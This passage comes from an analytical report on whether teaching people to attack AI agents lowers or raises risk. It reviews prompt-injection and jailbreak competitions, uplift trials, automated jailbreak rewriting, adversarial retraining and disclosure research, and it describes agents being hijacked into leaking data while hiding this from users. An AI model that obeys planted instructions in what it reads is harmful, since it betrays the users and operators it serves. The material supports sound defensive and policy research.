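These figures show where people stop, but not how much they improve. The levels become harder as weaker players drop out, so the pass rate could fall even if players were learning a lot. Some players also stopped only because they switched to the original version of the game. The three middle levels came in random order, so researchers could compare players who met a defence first with those who met it third. But players who met it third had already beaten two others, so they were probably better to begin with. A fairer test would send some newcomers straight to a hard level and others there after practice, whether or not they had passed the practice levels.

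People practise unevenly on Crucible, a free platform with a wider range of challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,674 users over 400 days. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active user made 37,698, or about 18% of all attempts. Roughly 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Users solved 49% of the challenges they tried, although only 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Persistence helps, which may be because people learn from their failures or because they get more chances. Users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, while those who failed spent 42 minutes. Many of the users who failed therefore didn't give up at once, and a lesson might have helped some of them.

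*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that 7.7% of about 560,000 practice attempts in the 2023 HackAPrompt competition succeeded, compared with 83.2% of about 41,600 final submissions. Most of this difference is probably due to selection rather than rapid learning, because entrants could practise first and then submit what had worked. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, and nobody solved the tenth. More recent competitions on agents don't measure what teaching adds either, because they don't compare taught and untaught entrants.

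### Trials in which the help came from an AI model

Researchers have run uplift trials in other fields, with an AI model as the resource. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through a series of tasks used in virology. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models as well as the web. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. They randomly assigned the 47 with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, and had the other ten alternate between the two.

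Two more trials tested hacking of ordinary computer systems. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a 157-person trial conducted for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people with similar penetration-testing experience. They randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent, and both spent eight hours attacking the same practice network.

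| Trial | What people had to do | Result without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | Lower accuracy | 4.16 times as accurate |
| RAND | Complete cyberattack challenges | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Find weaknesses in a network | Mean score of 26.75 | Mean score of 65.95 |

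The laboratory result rests on very few successes, four in the group with AI and five in the web group, which had no AI. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the web group's rate to 2.6 times it. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. Combining all the tasks suggested that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, though that estimate is also consistent with no benefit.

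AI helped novices a great deal with problems on a computer, but it gave no clear benefit to the participants in RAND's trial, who also worked on computers. Attacks on AI agents consist of text, so either result might apply to them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers say the participants in that trial almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI. They then tested AI agents available in April 2026 and found that the agents made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise. Trial results can therefore go out of date within months. The two biology studies used models from 2025, so their results may already be out of date.

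### How a course differs from an AI model

A model helps only while someone is using it, and its maker can restrict access or train it to refuse. Refusals may not be much of an obstacle, since about 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Students can still use what they learned after a course ends, and nobody can withdraw it, though it may become less useful as agents change.

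A course and an AI model can also make each other more or less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices can hijack a certain agent unaided, 20% can after a course, and 40% can with help from a model. If 60% can do it with both, the course adds 20 percentage points for novices who have the model, twice what it adds for those who don't. If only 42% can do it with both, the course adds just two points, because the model already provides most of what the course teaches. To tell these cases apart, a trial would need four groups: course only, model only, both, and neither.

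Training might make a model more useful to novices. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have. The laboratory trial can't test whether training would help, because Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups.

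### Whether skill matters when software writes the attacks

A novice may not need to write attacks at all. Yu, Liu and colleagues took 766 jailbreaks that had failed in their study and had an AI model rewrite each one up to 100 times. After rewriting, 729 of them (95%) worked. The test covered only the same task on GPT-3.5, but it shows that repeated automated rewriting can make up for a user's lack of skill.

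On Crucible, users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But users chose their own methods, and those who could write a program may have been more skilled anyway. Mulla and colleagues, who work for the company that runs Crucible, began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. This favoured automation, because people who gave up after a few tries counted as manual failures. On some challenges, users who succeeded by hand were faster than those who succeeded with automation.

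Average success rates can understate the skill of the best human attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that inexperienced people may make most of the attempts in an open competition, which lowers the average. Comparing humans with software by number of attempts isn't fair either, because software can make far more attempts in the same time.

Copying is another substitute for skill. In Tensor Trust, the attack game described in *What Victims Take Away*, players succeeded 16.4% of the time when they reused a text that someone had sent them, and 4.1% of the time when they were the first to use a text. Players mostly copied texts that had already worked, so the higher rate doesn't mean that copiers were better attackers. New texts still accounted for 48% of the successful hijacks that the researchers traced, because most attacks used them.

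Human judgement still made a difference in the network-hacking trial. On its own, the AI agent scored 76, better than the average person with or without AI. But it did not reach the internal part of the network, while 13 of the 20 people with AI did, as did three of the 20 without. The agent ran alone only once, and it might have got in with more attempts, as might a stronger model. The trial suggests that people are starting to contribute less by writing attacks and more by directing them, which a course could also teach.

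If tools do replace skill, training adds less to both attackers and defenders. For example, if training would have increased effective attacks by 2% and cut their success by 3%, it would have lowered aggregate risk by about 1.1%. If tools halve both effects, training still lowers risk, but only by about 0.5%.

The benefit and harm of training may not shrink equally, however. Large developers such as OpenAI already have automated attackers, so they may soon find most of what a trainee would have reported, while many criminals still lack good tools. In that case the benefit would fall faster than the harm. The harm could fall faster if criminals can buy working tools, while small companies still need trained staff to decide which of a tool's findings matter.

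Courses such as Microsoft's series also teach automation. A student who learns to run an attack tool may gain little understanding but make many more attempts. A trial that measured only the success rate per attempt would miss this uplift.

### Average uplift and uplift to the most capable few

The average gain in success rate can hide who benefits from a course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 misusers take a course and each attempts one attack. If the course raises everyone's chance of success from 2% to 4%, it adds about 20 successful attacks. If it instead helps only the five most capable, raising their chance from 10% to 60%, it adds two or three, and the average gain is only 0.25 percentage points. But if each of those five then builds a tool that gives 100 other attackers the same 50-point gain on one attempt each, the second course adds about 250 more.

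The argument that training raises risk depends mostly on how much training helps capable misusers, especially those who can invent attacks or build tools for others. The average improvement across all students matters more if most of the harm comes from many people attacking separately. A course that only helped beginners attack undefended chatbots could produce a high average improvement but add little risk, because most beginners in the game Gandalf could already beat an undefended chatbot.

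In the trial of penetration testers, AI raised the average score but not the top score. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the best score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. The people without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, including 11 serious ones. Each top score belongs to a single person, so the difference between them is weak evidence that AI doesn't help the best attackers.

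Other results suggest that AI helps the most capable people more. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. AI use was associated with large productivity gains among experienced teams but worse results among less skilled ones. The contest's organiser, the training company Hack The Box, published the data. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

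Tensor Trust also suggests that a working example is most useful to people who are already active. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, receiving an attack that worked, rather than one that failed, increased the chance of reusing it by 17.4 percentage points. Among players who had made none, the increase was 0.4 points. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. A course that only demonstrates attacks may therefore do little to turn uninterested people into attackers. But people enrol in courses because they are interested, and exercises also give them practice.

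The argument for training also depends on a capable minority, because most trainees won't find a weakness that an agent's maker has missed. Measuring how much training helps either minority would take a much larger trial than measuring its average effect, because so few participants would succeed, with or without training. Researchers could use a smaller trial if they recruited people who had already beaten the harder levels of a game like Gandalf and randomly offered half of them an advanced course.

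## Whether attack skill turns into better protection

Even when a trainee finds a weakness that an agent's maker has missed, nobody is safer until someone fixes it and the fix reaches the agents that criminals attack. Trainees can find and report weaknesses, but other people control the fixes and their rollout.

### Who can act at each step

Suppose a trainee discovers that a planted product review can make a shop's AI assistant email customers' addresses to a stranger. The shop built the assistant on another company's model. If the trainee tells the shop, the shop can remove the assistant's access to the address book or require a person to approve each email. Only the model's developer can retrain the model to resist the attack, but the developer can't change the permissions the shop has given the assistant.

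| Step | Who can act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | Trainees, the developer's staff, automated tools | Several people find the same weakness |
| Report it | Whoever found it | The finder keeps quiet, sells it, or tells only one of the companies involved |
| Retrain the model | The developer | The new model resists the reported attack but not a variant, or gets worse at ordinary work |
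| Limit the agent's permissions | The firm that uses the agent | The firm never hears of the weakness, or doesn't want to give up a useful feature |
| Deploy the fix | The developer for a hosted model, each operator for a downloaded one | Old copies stay in use |

A shop that runs a downloaded open model could in principle retrain its own copy, but it would need specialised staff.

Changing the agent's standing instructions takes much less work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of a short instruction telling an agent to treat whatever it reads as data and keep to the user's task. In one set of 949 trials, the instruction cut the rate of successful hijackings from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam, the company's own open model, and from 43.4% to 1.1% for the most easily hijacked model in the comparison. Any operator could add such an instruction in minutes, without waiting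 for a developer or for a trainee's discovery. But every trial used the same attack, and an attacker who adapted to the instruction would probably do better.

### What a public competition found

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026 is the best evidence on how well members of the public find weaknesses in agents. It ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Across 41 scenarios, entrants planted text in emails, code files, web pages and other material an agent would read. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user.

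The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model sometimes failed, but some failed much more often than others.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 (most resistant) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (least resistant) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Average attempts per success | About 200 | About 12 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

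These differences can help a firm even if nobody fixes anything. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt. A firm that chose the most resistant model over the least resistant one would have cut the attack success rate in this test by about 94%. Buying the most capable model wouldn't have achieved this, because general ability was only weakly related to resistance, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

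The rates are weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed. Entrants could read the conversation that led up to the attack, knew which action they had to trigger, and saw the result at once. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen an agent's input and output, and switched off extended reasoning for most models. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant has none of these advantages. On the other hand, each attack had to work within a single turn, so the competition didn't test attackers who build up to a harmful request over several messages.

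Entrants could also choose their targets, so a model's rate depends partly on which models the most skilled entrants spent their time attacking. This probably doesn't explain the large differences between models, since most had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher rates.

### Why successes grew in a nearly straight line

For every model, the total number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The success rate would have fallen if entrants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, and risen if they had been improving quickly. Several models did have a higher success rate between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think entrants may have discovered a method and then reused it.

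Repeating the same trick can produce a straight line, so the line does not prove that agents have an endless supply of weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a successful trick could count again if it was reworded or used in a different scenario. A person with one good method and plenty of time could add successes at a steady rate without discovering anything new.

The models also stayed the same throughout the competition. In a real product, a developer who learned of an attack might block it within days, and later copies would fail. The competition therefore measured how well people found attacks but not the effect of blocking them. To measure both, an organiser could retrain a model halfway through on the attacks collected so far. If the line then became much flatter, the early entrants would have made the later ones less successful, which is what the argument for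 training predicts.

### Which attacks transfer, and who found them

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model usually transferred well. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on weak models transferred poorly to strong ones. Of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, none succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

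An attack that works on a strong model is therefore much more useful to both defenders and criminals, because it can reveal a weakness in many other products. Trainees who practise on an easy target will mostly learn attacks that the strongest models already resist. However, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 rest on only 44 attacks, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. Many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the organisers repeated them on that same model.

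The 50 most active entrants, about 11% of the total, made around 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Even fewer people produced the most general attacks. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the families, including the largest, each came from a single person, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

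If these results are typical, doubling the number of trainees won't double the number of important discoveries. That weakens the case for teaching everyone, but it doesn't show that a few hand-picked experts would do as well. The organisers couldn't have known which four people would find the general attacks, and an open invitation is one way to reach people like them. It would also matter whether those four had learned from a course, from forums or by themselves, but the competition wasn't designed to find that out.

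### Who received the attacks

People who find attacks in a practice lab may not report them, but a competition organiser records every successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the British and American government institutes everything. Their public release was cautious, containing the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model.

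This arrangement limits leaks, but it also limits how much the attacks improve protection. The attacks that beat the most resistant model transferred best, and under these terms they went to that model's developer and to the governments. Rival developers, whose models were more vulnerable to these attacks, would see one only if an entrant had also tried it on their model.

CAISI plans to use the data to advise on the design of future competitions and to improve its security measurements. Better measurement can help buyers and pressure developers, but it takes longer to protect anyone than a fix does.

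### Earlier and later rounds

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger challenge that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants could attack an agent directly in conversation or plant instructions in its data. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

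As in the later competition, attacks on strong models transferred well, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably safer. Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. A comparison by release date showed only limited progress in resistance.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in 2025 and 3.2% in the later competition. These rates don't show whether agents became harder to attack, because the later competition used newer models and different scenarios, and rejected attacks that the agent's reply revealed. Researchers could measure progress by repeating some scenarios in each round and keeping them secret between rounds.

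Reflection lists further rounds of the later competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform for the era of agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest on agents as companies deploy them, which should avoid some of the artificial conditions of the earlier rounds. Developers evidently think the attacks are worth paying for, but they might pay for a good measure of their models' weaknesses even if it led to few fixes.

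### Why a larger haul of attacks can give a weaker defence

Once a developer has a collection of attacks, it can retrain the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model retrained on the larger of two collections of attacks was easier to hijack. The experiment used two small open models and two retraining methods. One method rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, and the other trained it to imitate examples of correct behaviour. The table gives each retrained copy's worst result against three unfamiliar attack methods.

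| Model and retraining method | Hijacked after training on the smaller haul | Hijacked after training on the larger haul |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 tasks | 19 of 40 tasks |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The larger set of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is large. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance. The two sets for Llama-8B were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of volume. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the rates describe known weak spots and not agents in general.

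He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition, since both tools earned a reward for every attack that worked, even if it only reworded an earlier one. Both had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, not in method. A model retrained on the results will learn to recognise the same method in different wordings, but may miss a new method.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to sort the attacks by method. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the methods in each tool's collection accounted for attacks from another source. One tool's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. The other tool's score stopped improving after the early stages, even as its collection kept growing.

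He and colleagues then built a third tool, which earned an extra reward for succeeding with a new method of attack. Its score reached about 0.60. Models retrained on its attacks were the hardest to hijack in all four set-ups, losing between one and eight of the 40 tasks. This tool also produced the largest collections, so the result doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume. But volume alone can't explain why the second-largest collection did worst in three set-ups. The researchers don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause, and they haven't checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

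Software, not trainees, generated all of these attacks. People may try a wider range of methods, or they may repeat themselves just as much when a contest rewards the number of successes, as part of the 2025 prize fund did. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 broad strategies, and an attempt usually combined several. One appeared in about half of all attempts, which suggests a good deal of repetition. But the strategies that worked best against coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best against agents that operate a computer screen or use other tools. Trainees who know different kinds of software might therefore add variety that a single group of enthusiasts would miss.

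Researchers could run the same experiment with human attacks, retraining one copy of a model on 1,000 attacks from five people and another on 1,000 attacks from 500 people. If the second copy were much harder to hijack, that would support broad public training. If not, a developer might do better to hire a small group of attackers.

Retraining can also make a model worse at its job. In the most extreme case, Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining and 15% afterwards, even with no attack under way. A developer might refuse to release a fix like that. A method from He and colleagues that also rewards individual steps avoided the loss, so developers need a good training method as well as a good collection of attacks.

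### Evidence that outsiders have lowered real risk

At least one developer, Reflection, has used outsiders' attacks to test and retrain a model. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its public contests, and Reflection tested its model Beam with Shade throughout development. Reflection also paid two companies for a total of 1,500 hours of human red teaming on harmful requests, and used the failures from earlier rounds to retrain Beam. Reflection's account doesn't show how much safer each group's attacks made the model, and the human red teamers were working under contract, not taking a public course.

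Comparing successive models provides a less direct measure. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were selected because they had already beaten it. But even if all 344 beat it again, the 45% overall rate means that about 37% of the other attacks did too, so the newer model still did much better. In Reflection's tests, a fixed attack hijacked DeepSeek V4 Flash 17.9% of the time and never hijacked the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

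Resistance to familiar attacks has therefore improved, at least in these two families. Outsiders' discoveries may have contributed, but so may the developers' own automated attackers or better training in general. The fixed attack in Reflection's tests was the default in a public test suite, so a developer could have prepared for it specifically.

An informal test suggests the same thing. In the challenge that Willison described, the public sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none extracted its secret. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But the assistant also had explicit instructions never to reveal secrets, change its own files or run commands because of an email, so it's impossible to tell how much of the protection came from the model.

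Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, could supply better evidence because they link a named person's discovery to a particular fix. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 and plans a security sprint with outside researchers. The size of a reward shows how much a company values a rare discovery, but not how many people make one. A company might raise its top reward because outsiders keep finding serious flaws, or because they have stopped finding them and need a stronger incentive.

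Before counting such a programme in favour of training, we would want to know how many valid reports concerned agents, how quickly the company fixed the flaws, and how many its own staff and tools would soon have found anyway. It would also help to know whether the people who reported them had taken a course.

Training could also reduce risk by bringing people into defensive work. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public Microsoft contest in which entrants tried to make an email assistant take unauthorised actions. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) explains that one aim of the contest was to teach people about indirect prompt injection. A third-prize winner who worked on training language models said the contest had prompted them to rethink the importance of safety. That is encouraging, since someone in that job can act on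 the lesson. But it's one comment from a person already in the field, so it isn't evidence that contests bring new people into defence.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

Much of the value of finding weaknesses depends on whether developers can finish fixing them. David C and Gavish both doubt that they can, and recent tests support them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports tests in which Gemini 4 Argon attacked a range of models. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant model, withstanding 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 tries but only 66% when the attacker had the most tries the researchers allowed. A model that looks safe in a short test may therefore fail against an attacker who makes more attempts.

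Retraining can still make attacks much harder. He and colleagues attacked an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, with software that rewrote its injections for up to 248 attempts. It hijacked the original model in 37 of 40 tasks and the retrained one in four. The software relied on a small language model, and the researchers acknowledge that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. *TRACER* (2026), which describes another retraining method, claims resistance only to known kinds of attack and recommends adding safeguards that operate while the agent is running.

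A defence that stops nine attacks in ten is very useful if attackers have to pay for each attempt or risk detection, but less useful against someone who can send a million emails for almost nothing. The benefit of retraining therefore depends partly on whether the firm running the agent notices repeated attempts and blocks the sender.

The *Agent Swarms* tests also suggest that collecting known methods may become less useful. Giving the attacking software a database of strategies helped a weaker model more than a stronger one. As automated attackers get stronger, a trainee will have to find something quite unusual to improve a large developer's fix.

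### Limiting what agents may do

If some attacks will always succeed, a firm can also reduce the damage they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attacks on a payment agent succeed and each success costs $10,000. The expected loss is $500 per attack. Retraining the model to cut the success rate to 1% reduces the expected loss to $100. Requiring a person to approve any payment above $500 reduces it to $25, even if the success rate stays at 5%, because each success then costs at most $500. This assumes that the approver catches every bad payment. Doing both reduces the expected loss to $5.

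Dziemian and colleagues argue that better training of individual models won't be enough, because the same attacks worked across many scenarios and models. They say designers should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions.

He and colleagues tested one such design, called CaMeL. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and another model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted material. With Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of prewritten attacks fell from 33.3% to 1.7% without retraining. The protected agent completed 57.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% for the unprotected agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 44.5%. Fixing the plan in advance also works poorly for some tasks, such as research in which each page determines what to read next.

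Restricting permissions has a similar drawback. An assistant that isn't allowed to send email can't leak anything that way, but it can't reply to messages either. Approval rules fail if people click "yes" without reading, which is likely when an agent asks forty times a day. Firms will probably accept strict limits on payments more readily than on tasks they use an agent to speed up.

The case for limiting agents' permissions changes what kind of training would help. Ordinary staff can decide, without discovering a new attack, that an agent that reads strangers' emails shouldn't also be able to move money. To do so, they need to believe the danger is real and know which permissions to remove. Attack practice may help convince them of the danger, as it seemed to in Mink's experiment, where more of the students on the attack course came to think their own computers were insecure. But a live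 demonstration and a lesson on permissions might achieve much the same without teaching anyone to carry out the attack.

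## Whether the case for disclosure in ordinary software carries over to AI agents

Security researchers have long argued over whether to publish the flaws they find in ordinary software. Many favour publishing them, known as disclosure, usually after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. If their reasons also apply to AI agents, the experience with software supports public training in attacking agents.

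AI researchers have used the software case for disclosure before. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that other teams published similar models and defended the decision with ideas from software security. Grover's developers, whose model wrote fake news articles, reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe think such arguments often make sense for software, but depend on facts that differ from field to field.

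### Why openness can help

The case for disclosure in ordinary software has three premises. Attackers will find flaws anyway, so secrecy gives little protection. Disclosure leads to fixes, because it shows programmers what to repair and puts pressure on vendors to repair it. Those fixes spread fast, so criminals have little time to use what they read.

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) contrasts computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with soldiers' cliché that loose lips sink ships. Swire thinks each suits its own field. An army hides its land mines because revealing their locations would bring it little useful advice from outsiders. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can change the code.

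Swire's model rates factors as high or low, not numerically. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) explains that one factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. On this factor, an AI agent is more like software than like a minefield, because an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant as the victim and rehearse on it for weeks. Secrecy about the agent's weaknesses therefore won't protect it for long. The vendor can close accounts that send suspicious messages, but it can't stop someone from practising on a downloaded model.

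The evidence on whether publicity leads to fixes is mixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, cite a study in which early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and a theoretical analysis that favours a deadline to push the vendor to finish the patch, rather than secrecy or instant publication. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software. Both papers could be right, since a vendor can repair flaws promptly and still keep producing them.

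### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla asks whether a researcher who is the first to find a flaw should publish it. If the researcher publishes it with a patch, criminals will attack computers that haven't been patched. If the researcher says nothing, nobody else may ever find the flaw, but a criminal might find it and use it in secret until someone notices and publishes it.

Let d be the chance that a criminal would find the flaw, s the harm done during the secret period, and w the harm done after publication. Disclosure reduces expected harm only if

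d · (s + w) > w

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing a flaw saves $1 million if attackers would have found it anyway and costs $4 million if they would not have. Disclosure then pays only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. If automatic updates cut the $4 million loss to $250,000, disclosure pays whenever that chance is above 20%. Fast patching therefore matters as much as the chance of rediscovery.

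To estimate d, Rescorla analysed 1,391 flaws from a public database. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find flaws introduced in any given year at a falling rate. Among the yearly groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Under assumptions that favoured disclosure, the stock took about two and a half years to halve, but the data were also consistent with no decline. If the stock is large enough to shrink this slowly, a criminal is unlikely to find the same flaw as a researcher.

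Rescorla points out that even if criminals would eventually find every flaw, most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal does at least 12% more harm than publication by a researcher. Rescorla doubts that the difference is so large, partly because, by one estimate, criminals' secrets leak after about a month.

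Other security specialists objected that different people tend to find the same flaws. When Thor Lancelot Simon made this point on a mailing list, Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. RAND later got rare access to a private collection of zero-days, flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call RAND's analysis the most sophisticated on rediscovery up to 2019, and say it supports Rescorla but doesn't settle the question.

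Rescorla's conclusion covers only the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. Rescorla says that research into new kinds of flaw, or into automated ways of finding them, may well be worthwhile, and that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. The developer of a hosted agent often can, because the model runs on the developer's computers and users never receive a patch that criminals could study. In that case w is close to zero, and private reporting is worthwhile even if d is small. This supports reporting a weakness to the developer, but not teaching the attack to everyone.

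### What attackers did after disclosure

Arora and colleagues collected some of the first data on attackers' behaviour. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so they could be fairly sure any suspicious traffic was an attack. Over nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003, they looked for attacks on 328 flaws and found attacks on only 44.

Publishing a flaw that had no patch raised the number of attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, relative to flaws that stayed secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public lowered that number by 0.48. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, raised it by 0.25, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

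These averages are less reliable than they look. The 0.74 is the mean of eight comparisons between successive periods. In the first three, publication appeared to add between 1.7 and 2.6 attacks a day, with standard errors about as large as the effects. In the other five, the average effect was close to zero. In a regression that allowed for differences between flaws, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 attacks a day, and patched flaws attracted more attacks than published flaws without a patch. When the researchers also allowed for the passage of time, patching a known flaw again reduced attacks.

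The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if there was one. This suggests that attackers learn where to look from the patches themselves.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that researchers published at once with flaws they first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, according to a summary for the LSE. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, especially when researchers were reporting many other flaws at the same time. It didn't change the total number of attacks. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slight fall in the total, but it also used data from 960 clients of a security company, so it may not be independent evidence.

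In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that criminals or spies had exploited before anyone disclosed them, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, which counts against the one-month estimate that Rescorla relied on. But 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

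| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Flaws before and after publication, without a patch | 0.74 more attacks per computer per day |
| Mitra and Ransbotham | Immediate publication and private reporting first | Earlier and wider attacks, but the same total |
| Bilge and Dumitras | Flaws already in secret use, before and after disclosure | Up to 100,000 times as many attacks |

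The last two results are compatible. Every flaw in Mitra and Ransbotham's study eventually became public, so the study shows the effect of warning the vendor first, not of keeping the flaw secret. Bilge and Dumitras compared secrecy with publicity, but only for flaws that attackers had already used, which are the ones whose attacks other criminals would most want to copy. They also measured growth by counting different malicious files, some of which were probably repackaged copies.

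Most published flaws attract no attacks. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites studies in which criminals exploited about 15% of disclosed flaws and used the same exploits for two or three years before replacing them. Bilge and Dumitras report that exploits for 42% of flaws appeared within 30 days of disclosure, but that is probably 42% of the flaws that criminals exploited, not of all disclosed flaws.

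The studies support the premise that some attackers find flaws unaided, but these attackers are few and hit few targets. Publishing a flaw leads other attackers to exploit it. A course that demonstrates an attack on an agent could have the same effect if the attack still works and criminals have a reason to copy it.

### What makes knowledge more useful to one side

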